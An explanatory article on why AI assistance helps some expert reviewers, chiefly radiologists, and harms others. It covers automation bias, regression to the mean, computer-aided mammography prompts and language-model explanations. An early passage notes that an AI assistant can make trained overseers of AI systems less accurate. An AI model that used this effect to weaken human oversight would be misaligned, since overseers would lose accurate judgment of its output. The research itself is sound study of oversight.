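# Why AI assistance helps some expert reviewers and harms others

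## How one AI tool can help one expert and harm another

AI assistance means showing an expert an AI system's prediction, critique or explanation while the expert keeps the decision. For example, software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist, or a model comments on code that a programmer is reviewing. Evaluations usually compare a group's average performance with and without the tool. But an average effect near zero can mean that the tool did nothing, or that it helped some people about as much as it hurt others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found no average improvement among 227 radiologists, yet the AI helped where the radiologists were uncertain and did harm where they were confident.

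The same AI tool can help one expert and harm another, which matters for overseers, the people who judge whether an AI system's output or behaviour is acceptable. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that unaided people find hard to judge, and one obvious method is to give the overseer an AI assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind with raters who checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. With practice, the raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, the practised raters did worse with an assistant that showed its verdicts and confidence than they did alone. If that holds more widely, an organisation that trains its overseers but leaves the assistant unchanged could end up with an assistant that makes their judgements less accurate.

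### The terms

The effect of assistance is an expert's performance with the AI minus the same expert's performance without it. Whether the effect is positive or negative can depend on how performance is measured. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the expert flags, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that the expert passes. Suppose a reader sees 100 scans that show cancer and 900 that don't. If the reader flags 80 of the cancers and passes 810 of the healthy scans, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%. With an AI, the same reader might flag 90 cancers but pass only 765 healthy scans. Overall accuracy would drop from 89% to 85.5%, but a hospital might still accept 45 more false alarms to find 10 more cancers.

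Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often that person is right. A reader who reports 80% confidence on a batch of cases and gets about 80% of them right is well calibrated. Someone who knows which of their answers are likely to be wrong has some basis for deciding when to let the AI change them.

People err in both directions when they weigh an AI's output against their own judgment. Giving the output too much weight is called automation bias, and giving it too little is called automation neglect. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the older definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues. That definition covers following wrong advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the tool failed to flag it (an omission error).

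Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is a harder test than beating the unaided human. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that people working with an AI more accurate than themselves can beat their unaided performance by always following it, which raises the question of why they are needed.

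### Counting repairs and new mistakes

For yes/no decisions, a little arithmetic shows how the same tool can produce opposite effects. Compare the answer an expert would give alone with the AI's answer, and assume for now that nothing changes where the two match. On a share q1 of all cases the expert alone is wrong and the AI right, so switching repairs a mistake. On a share q2 the expert alone is right and the AI wrong, so switching creates one. Call the chance of switching a in the q1 cases and h in the q2 cases. Then:

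effect = q1 × a − q2 × h

We need to keep a and h separate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right on two thirds of cases and people who follow it on two thirds of cases. They score 100% if they override only its mistakes, but 33.3% if they override only its correct answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues that sorts disagreements into four outcomes. People who start out wrong either accept or refuse good advice, which gives a, and people who start out right either resist or accept bad advice, which gives h.

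Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, its errors are independent of the expert's, and every expert has a = 0.5 and h = 0.3. An expert with 70% unaided accuracy is wrong on 30% of cases, and the AI is right on 85% of those, so q1 is 25.5%. Similarly, q2 is 15% of 70%, or 10.5%. The expert gains 12.75 points from repairs and loses 3.15 to new mistakes, for a net gain of 9.6 points. An expert with 95% unaided accuracy ends up about 2.2 points worse, because the AI has few mistakes to repair and many more chances to introduce new ones.

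| Unaided accuracy | q1 | q2 | Effect (points) | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25.50% | 10.50% | +9.60 | 79.60% |
| 88% | 10.20% | 13.20% | +1.14 | 89.14% |
| 95% | 4.25% | 14.25% | −2.15 | 92.85% |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. In a department with two readers at 70% and nine at 95%, the average effect would be almost exactly zero. The break-even point is an unaided accuracy of about 90%, which is above the AI's 85%, so an expert can be more accurate than the AI and still benefit from it. The expert with the largest gain doesn't reach complementarity, because 79.6% is still below the AI's accuracy alone. Under these assumptions, only experts with unaided accuracy between roughly 80% and 90% are more accurate with the AI's help than either they or the AI would be alone.

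One can also write the formula another way. The difference q1 − q2 always equals the AI's accuracy minus the expert's, whatever the pattern of errors. Therefore:

effect = a × (AI accuracy − unaided accuracy) + (a − h) × q2

The first part is the effect of leaning towards the AI without being able to tell when it is right, which is a loss for any expert who is better than the AI. The second part is the gain from telling good advice from bad. Only this gain can offset a strong expert's loss from the first part.

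Real errors are rarely independent, since some cases, such as blurry images, are hard for everyone. Correlated errors shrink q1 and q2 by the same amount, so they reduce the second part without changing the first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model answered 68.9% of questions correctly, while the majority vote of lay raters was right on 49.9%. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15.5% of questions, but the actual share was 8.9%.

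The formula also leaves out changes in attention on cases where the reader and the tool would have agreed. A reader who relaxes because a tool is running may get a case wrong that both would have got right, and a reader with time to spare may catch something that both would have missed. Even for disagreements, "switching" can be misleading. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. Those participants may simply have stopped looking, and so never formed the right answer that the formula counts as abandoned. The formula doesn't account for deskilling either, which is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automated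 help.

### Where the switching rates come from

The example gave every expert the same a and h, which is probably wrong. The two also tend to move together, so a tool that raises a will often raise h. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Some saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, an explanation, or both. The share of trials on which people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest version to 66.9% with the richest. Scores rose because participants followed the AI more often and it was usually right. They did not get better at telling good advice from bad. By the formula, following the AI more often in this way would lower the accuracy of an expert who is better than the AI.

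In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive the outcome from the evidence that the worker and the AI each hold. They treat a case as a pool of cues, or separate pieces of evidence, with some held by the worker and some by the AI. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already holds. An ideal reasoner who allows for overlap can't lose accuracy by seeing the AI's view. A worker who ignores overlap treats all of the AI's evidence as new and so counts the shared part twice. Agarwal and colleagues call the general form of this mistake "signal dependence neglect".

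Knowing more can make AI assistance more dangerous because, in the model, an expert who holds more of the pool of cues will, on average, share more of them with an AI that draws its cues at random. Suppose there are 100 equally informative cues and the AI has 40. An expert who also has 40 will share about 16 with the AI, and gains accuracy even when double-counting them. An expert who has 80 will share about 32. If this expert makes the same error by giving the AI's evidence full weight, Kong and colleagues' formula implies slightly lower accuracy than the expert had alone.

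If people give the AI's advice full weight, double-counting can harm them only when overlap exceeds one half, and this threshold rises as trust falls. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, and estimated that they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, overlap would have to exceed about 86% before double-counting could make anyone do worse than they would alone. Automation neglect therefore wastes good advice but can also protect people from the effects of double-counting.

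### The picture in 2024

The broadest evidence from before the current generation of models is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of human or AI alone by 0.23.

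That shortfall depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The combination trailed the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better, but beat both, by 0.46, where the human was better. Being better than the AI therefore isn't enough to predict that an expert will be harmed. These results don't necessarily contradict the worry about strong experts, because an expert somewhat better than the AI may fall in the range where both benefit, like the 88% expert in the table.

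Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They point to experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks and sometimes told participants how accurate the AI was on that type of case. On bird photographs, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55% and the combination 69%. By the rewritten formula, people in the bird task would have lost accuracy if they had switched as readily to wrong advice as to right advice, so they must have had some ability to tell the two apart. In the hotel task, people could have reached 69% without that ability by switching to the AI's answer in 78% of disagreements, regardless of who was right.

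Results vary a lot between experiments, and most of the experiments predate current generative models. The same three researchers have since automated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI. They find a similar pattern, in which people working with AI do better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35.

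Some of the shortfall may reflect how researchers designed the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants would probably struggle to learn when to trust the AI. Results were somewhat better with feedback, but the evidence was tentative, and no experiment had varied only the feedback.

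### Lucky scores and regression to the mean

All these figures compare group averages, so they can't show whether one participant gained while another lost. To find out, an investigator has to score each person with and without the AI and check whether the effect differs between strong and weak performers. Regression to the mean complicates this comparison, because people with an extreme score on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next.

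If 100 equally good readers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, read 25 cases without AI, about ten will score 92% or more by chance alone (at least 23 right), and about eleven will score 68% or less (17 or fewer right). Suppose an investigator labels the first group experts and the second group weak readers, then gives everyone another 25 cases, again without AI. Both groups will average about 80% this time, so the experts' scores will fall and the weak readers' scores will rise. If the readers had used an AI that had no effect on the second test, it would have appeared to help the weak readers and harm the experts.

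The arithmetic predicts that same pattern for a tool that works, which makes the artefact hard to spot. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns of the same problem in health programmes, where patients picked for unusually high costs will tend to cost less the next year even without the programme. A comparison group that takes both tests without AI shows how much of the shift is due to luck. An investigator can also measure unaided skill on one set of cases and the effect of assistance on another, so that a lucky run on the first set doesn't count as a loss on the second.

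## Computer prompts in breast screening: weaker readers helped, the best hindered

Long before today's AI models, a computer tool in British breast screening may have helped weaker experts and hindered the best. A screening reader looks at X-ray images of a woman's breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Computer-aided detection software adds marks, called prompts, to areas that might show an abnormality, so that the reader doesn't overlook them. The reader still judges whether a marked area looks like cancer. The software became available in 1998, and by 2008 US clinics used it for 74% of screening mammograms, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Computer aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*.

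Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested one such product, the R2 ImageChecker, for the British screening programme. Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) read mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Screening had caught 40 of these cancers, and readers had missed the other 20, which a panel of experts could later see on the same films. Each reader read every case twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart.

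Taylor and colleagues found that the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity, and they found no evidence that the prompts affected able and less able readers differently. A second study used films chosen to favour the software. A reader had previously missed each of the 44 cancers, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the software marked. Sensitivity rose from 0.78 to 0.81, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.003 to 0.064, so even this increase fell just short of significance.

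The prompts seem to have influenced the readers' decisions. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, used the first study's data to compare each reader's decisions on the same cancer with and without prompts. Of 2,988 pairs of decisions, 220 changed from a miss without prompts to a recall with them, and 202 changed the other way. Many of these changes would have happened anyway, because experts don't always give the same answer twice. But more decisions improved than got worse when the software had marked the cancer (147 against 113), and more got worse than improved when it hadn't (89 against 73).

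A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the prompts' correctness made no difference. But that calculation treats every reading as independent, and the same 50 people read the same 60 cancers, so the evidence is probably weaker than that figure suggests.

The readers also left most of the possible benefit unused. Working alone, they missed a cancer 741 times, and the software had marked the right spot in 314 of those readings. If they had acted on every correct prompt and still caught every cancer they caught alone, their sensitivity would have risen by about 10 percentage points, but it rose by about half a point.

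### Sorting readers by ability and cancers by difficulty

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, asked whether the effect depended on who was reading and how hard the cancer was. They defined the difficulty of a cancer, d, as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because all 50 readers caught them, and the average was 0.24. For a reader's ability, s, they used a standard index, again measured without prompts:

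s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. A reader who catches 80% of cancers and passes 85% of healthy cases scores 0.65, and so does one who catches 75% and passes 90%. The 50 readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76.

They then fitted two logistic regressions, one for readings without prompts and one for readings with them. Each predicts the log-odds of recall, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that a given reader recalls a given cancer. The possible terms were powers of difficulty and ability, on a similar log-odds scale, and products of the two. The procedure started with a constant and added a term only when the better fit outweighed a penalty for complexity. Both final models kept at least one product term, which means that the estimated effect of difficulty varied with the reader's ability. The estimated impact of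 the prompts is the difference between the two predictions:

impact(d, s) = p with prompts − p without prompts

For a cancer that half the readers missed, the highest-scoring reader's modelled chance of recall was 0.735 without prompts and 0.510 with them. The largest estimated gain was for a slightly below-average reader (ability 0.51) and a cancer that 28% of readers missed, where the chance rose from 0.663 to 0.750.

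To check these estimates against the raw data, Povyakalo and colleagues split the readers and the cancers into two groups each, choosing cutoffs where the pattern in a plot of the estimated impact seemed to change. An ability cutoff of 0.65 separated six "highly discriminating" readers from the other 44, and a difficulty cutoff of 0.5 separated 15 harder cancers from 45 easier ones.

| Readers | Cancers | Sensitivity without prompts | Change with prompts (95% interval) |
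|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | 0.898 | +0.016 (0.003 to 0.028) |
| 44 less discriminating | 15 harder | 0.293 | not significant |
| 6 most discriminating | 45 easier | 0.922 | not significant |
| 6 most discriminating | 15 harder | 0.404 | −0.145 (−0.257 to −0.034) |

The two entries without numbers are based on *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on the same trial by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues. The other figures give a rough estimate of their combined effect. The 44 readers made 1,977 readings of the easier cancers without prompts, so a gain of 0.016 is about 32 extra cancers caught. The six made 89 readings of the harder ones, so a loss of 0.145 is about 13 extra cancers missed. Together that is a net gain of about 19, close to the whole trial's net gain of 18. The two remaining groups must therefore have contributed almost nothing in total, although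 a gain in one could have offset a loss in the other.

The trial's gains were more than twice as large as its losses, so Povyakalo and colleagues are only partly right to describe its null result as positive and negative effects cancelling out. The total effect looks tiny mainly because the weaker readers gained only 1.6 points on cancers they already caught 90% of the time.

### What a missing prompt does

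The software did worst on the harder cancers, where readers most needed help. It correctly marked only 4 of the 15 harder cancers, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. (These add up to 41, but another table in the same paper gives 45 correctly marked cancers.) On the harder cancers, a reader would usually have seen either no prompt or prompts in the wrong place.

A missing prompt can reassure a reader who is unsure. In one evaluation, the software produced an average of about two marks per case, most of them false, so a film with no marks stood out and was quite likely to be healthy. On healthy films that the software left unmarked, readers' false recalls fell from 15.5% without prompts to 9.7% with them. But the same reassurance could lead a reader to drop a correct suspicion about a film with a hard-to-detect cancer. The best readers had more correct suspicions to drop, because without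 prompts they caught 40% of the harder cancers, while the others caught 29%.

The product's labelling warned readers not to drop a finding because the software had failed to mark it. But observers who sat with readers during the trial and in everyday practice saw some of them treat a missing prompt as evidence against recall. Prompts could also influence a reader without changing a decision already made. A reader who expects prompts may be less inclined to recall a doubtful case on the first look, and then no prompt appears.

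The most direct test is in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues. They assembled 60 new cases, 30 with cancer, and made sure that the software had failed on 20 of the cancers. Nine of those had no marks and 11 had marks only in the wrong place. Twenty readers from the original trial read the films with prompts and caught 52% of the cancers. This was so low that the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 19 other readers saw the same films without prompts and caught 68%.

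Six experienced readers then reviewed the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those cancers, the figures were 61% with prompts and 73% without.

| Cancers | Caught with prompts | Caught without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No marks (5) | 33% | 54% |
| Marks only in the wrong place (9) | 55% | 67% |
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |

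Some of the readers with prompts didn't notice how badly the software was doing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting.

Unlike the original trial, these experiments had different people read the films with and without prompts, and the researchers couldn't assign them at random, which weakens the comparison. The group with prompts caught fewer cancers, even where the software had marked the right spot, and cleared slightly more of the healthy cases (90% against 86%). Greater reluctance to recall anyone in that group would explain both differences. Reluctance alone doesn't easily explain why the gap was 21 points on unmarked cancers and only 9 on correctly marked ones, but the 21-point figure comes from just five cancers.

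Taplin and colleagues also found this effect when the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software. The radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible lesion when the software left it unmarked than when they worked without the software, according to Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the paper forms from the original trial to see which areas each reader had marked as suspicious. With prompts, readers were 2.0 points more likely to call a cancerous area suspicious if the software had marked it correctly, and 3.7 points less likely if it hadn't. About 13.5% of the recalls of women with less obvious cancers were based on an area other than the cancer, but they still count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. These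 recalls were equally common with and without prompts, so they probably don't explain the other results.

### How much of the best readers' loss was luck?

The evidence that missing prompts mislead readers is fairly good, but the claim that prompts hinder the best readers in particular is much less secure. That claim rests on six people and a net loss of about 13 detections. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose both dividing lines after seeing where the estimated effects changed sign. The 95% intervals don't account for that choice, so they are too narrow. The follow-up experiments didn't compare stronger and weaker readers, so they don't test the claim.

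Regression to the mean could also produce this pattern, since the researchers chose the top six readers using the same unprompted readings that served as the baseline. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that readers' ability scores had no statistically significant correlation with their sensitivity (p = 0.08). If high scores came mostly from passing healthy cases, choosing high scorers wouldn't favor readers who had been lucky at spotting cancers.

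This reply is unconvincing, because a p-value of 0.08 with 50 readers is weak evidence that there is no correlation. More importantly, the six caught 40.4% of the harder cancers, the ones in question, against 29.3% for everyone else. Povyakalo and colleagues treat that difference as not statistically significant, which makes the problem worse. If the six were really no better than the others on hard cancers, they would have caught only about 29% on a second reading without prompts, a fall of 11 points compared with the 14.5 observed. If their lead was entirely real, the prompts could account for the whole fall. The truth is probably in between, and the trial had no second unprompted reading that could settle it.

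The weaker readers' gain is less open to this objection. The 44 made up most of the sample, so their average was already close to the overall average. Without prompts, they caught 89.8% of the easier cancers, compared with 90.1% for all 50 readers. Regression towards that overall average would explain only about 0.3 of the 1.6-point gain.

Alberdi and colleagues' 2008 analysis is a better answer to the objection. They measured ability and difficulty over both sets of readings to avoid this bias, so a lucky session without prompts counts no more towards a reader's ability than a lucky session with them. They still estimated that the top 10–20% of readers missed more cancerous areas of moderate difficulty when they had prompts. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but the analysis used the same trial and readers, so it isn't a replication.

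It also creates a problem for the proposed mechanism. That part of the analysis covered only cancerous areas that the software had marked correctly, so a missing prompt can't have reassured anyone about them. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the prompts may simply distract the best readers, or that these readers see so many false prompts that they become less suspicious of a doubtful spot when it is marked. If the second explanation is right, even a correct prompt could lead a good reader to dismiss a cancer.

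## Wrong AI suggestions in medical imaging

Researchers can test who follows an AI's mistakes by planting wrong suggestions among right ones, or by picking cases that a real system got wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues used the first method in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

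Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The radiologists had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so neither figure in these pairs is their accuracy without AI, and the experiment can't show how they would have done alone. A gap of 60 points combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and the 12 mammograms may also have been harder than the rest.

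The three groups of radiologists were within three percentage points of each other in accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They may have known the right category more often to begin with, or been more willing to stick to it. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

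Wrong advice may mislead physicians just as easily when it comes from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Cancers that the AI missed

A radiologist can see a wrong category on the screen and question it, but when an AI misses a cancer, the screen shows nothing to question. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied both kinds of error with ten British screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the system got wrong. It had missed 14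 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For healthy cases the AI falsely marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they made fewer false recalls despite the marks.

In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a healthy case as suspicious when they read it without AI, but only two did so with it. The AI had put three marks on the case, with suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. These low scores may have reassured the readers.

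But everyone read without AI first, so a general reluctance to recall women in the second session could also explain both changes. The eye-tracking is some evidence against this. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, and a general change between sessions should have affected the other cases too. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of about 6%, which seems too small to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Many readers probably looked at the cancer and decided against recall.

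*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and became more accurate. But spending less time on the rest of the breast could also make them miss a cancer in an area that the AI leaves unmarked.

### Gains and losses in the same readers

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) measured both the benefit and the harm in the same people. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI gave at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. Each session included some scans with AI and some without, so a general change between sessions is less of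 a concern than in the mammography study.

| Readers (three in each group) | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Very experienced | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| All nine | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Average specificity didn't change, but it fell by 15 points in the inexperienced group and rose in the other two. None of these group changes was statistically significant.

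The readers' ratings of the falsely marked arteries are stronger evidence. Inexperienced readers chose "certainly not present" for 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but only seven with it. Very experienced readers chose it 19 times in both conditions. The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI nine times without AI and 21 times with it.

So the inexperienced readers had started out just as sure as the experts that these arteries were clear, and with as many right answers. In the accounting of repairs and new mistakes, they differed from the experts in having a higher h, the chance of switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

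Legal concerns may explain some extra follow-up. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that such concerns would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm.

### When the AI gives reasons

A large language model can back its diagnosis with a written argument. A reader can check the argument, but a good argument for a wrong diagnosis may also be persuasive. Song and colleagues (2026) studied this with ten readers and 100 chest cases, as described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. They used GPT-5, which worked from image descriptions that radiologists had written and was right on 76% of cases, and GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves and was right on 27%.

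Better arguments made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept incorrect ones (1.71). If a reader would otherwise accept 40% of incorrect suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises that to about 53%. Readers with greater expertise were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (0.54), which would lower the same 40% to about 26%. Readers who were more confident in their own answers were also less likely to accept them (0.80).

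In one case, the model diagnosed a chest wall mass as the wrong kind of tumour. Its argument scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers first misdiagnosed a diabetic man's lung disease. After the model suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, all five reached that diagnosis, which was correct.

Explanations don't always make wrong advice more dangerous. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The other two kinds, a diagnosis with little or no explanation and a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, made no significant difference.

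When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw little or no explanation and 63% to 80% for those who saw the list. These rates are uncertain because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. The results don't necessarily conflict with Song and colleagues', because showing the reasoning might help on average even if a more convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis is harder to resist.

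In their preprint *The Expertise Paradox*, Schramm and colleagues (2026) studied which readers benefit from a language model's suggestions on 40 difficult brain MRI scans. Each of 12 readers wrote down the main finding and listed three possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on the reader's description, and the reader could revise the list. An answer counted as correct if the three diagnoses included the true one. The results below are from AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*. The last column is the range for three models working from each group's descriptions.

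| Readers (four in each group) | Alone | With GPT-4.1 | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% | 63.2–67.1% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% | 71.8–77.6% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% | 78.8–83.8% |

The neurology and neurosurgery residents gained the most, even though their less complete descriptions led to the worst advice. They still did no better than the models did with the same descriptions. The neuroradiologists did better with GPT-4.1 than either they or the models did alone. This would be complementarity, but their 4.4-point gain wasn't statistically significant.

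Much of the difference in gains comes from how many mistakes each group originally made. The net gain equaled 34% of the original mistakes for neurology and neurosurgery residents, 36% for radiology residents and 26% for neuroradiologists. In a similar experiment reported by ReachMD, trainees improved from 62.5% to 81.1% with a language model's help, and board-certified radiologists from 80.7% to 90.2%. The trainees gained about twice as many points, but both groups eliminated about half their mistakes. Juniors may therefore gain more without being better at using advice.

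### Do the people who gain most also face the most risk?

It seems plausible that junior reviewers gain the most from correct advice, because they have more mistakes to fix, and lose the most from wrong advice, because they are more willing to give up a correct answer. There is fairly good evidence for each effect separately, but much less that both occur in the same people.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of invented breast cases, with either a sensible or a misleading AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with sensible estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. The rate for advanced residents barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment,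 nobody worked without an estimate, so the study doesn't show how much the early-stage residents gained from sensible ones.

Other studies measure only the gain. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency physicians chest X-rays with an AI that was always right. When physicians had initially ruled out a subtle collapsed lung, the AI's alert led them to order a CT scan 62% of the time. The 62% figure is an estimate of a, the chance of accepting a correction, but the study can't estimate h because its AI made no mistakes.

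In a study of skin disease, the people who deferred most to the AI were the least accurate without it, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe. Non-experts followed wrong explanations from a language model, while clinicians tended to catch the errors. However, the two groups did different tasks, with non-experts judging whether a mole was cancerous and clinicians listing possible diagnoses.

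In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, inexperienced readers gained more from AI than experienced readers did, and were also misled by it more, measured against their own unaided readings. It is the clearest case of both effects in the same people, but it had only three inexperienced readers.

Inexperienced reviewers don't always benefit from AI feedback. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of the arm and hand. AI feedback generally improved accuracy, but it didn't help the students on images that showed an injury or disease.

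Experience doesn't guarantee protection against wrong AI suggestions. Veteran readers in a study by Taib and colleagues did much worse on cancers that the AI had missed. Experience may protect better against false marks, because an expert can inspect and reject them. Advanced residents in a study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues resisted low risk estimates for cancers, and recommended the right next step in 96% of those cases. But they were given a written description of the lesion, so they didn't have to find it.

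### What changes when AI errors are rarer

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than it normally would be in a clinic. Sánchez makes this objection to Dratsch and colleagues' study, where 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong and the radiologists' decisions had no consequences for patients. Such experiments can show how susceptible people are to wrong advice, but not whether a tool does more harm than good.

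Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher on the skin disease study, told Zewe that the model hurt non-experts' performance more when it was wrong than it helped when it was right. Non-experts still improved overall because the model was usually right.

To apply the q1/q2 accounting to two hypothetical readers, suppose a junior working alone is right on 70% of cases and a senior on 90%. The junior accepts the AI's correction 80% of the time and gives up a right answer for a wrong suggestion 70% of the time. For the senior, these rates are 50% and 30%. As before, the AI's errors are independent of the reader's.

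| AI wrong on | Junior's repairs (points) | Junior's new mistakes (points) | Junior's net effect | Senior's net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 12.0 | 24.5 | −12.5 | −11.0 |
| 30% | 16.8 | 14.7 | +2.1 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 21.6 | 4.9 | +16.7 | +1.8 |
| 2% | 23.5 | 1.0 | +22.5 | +4.4 |

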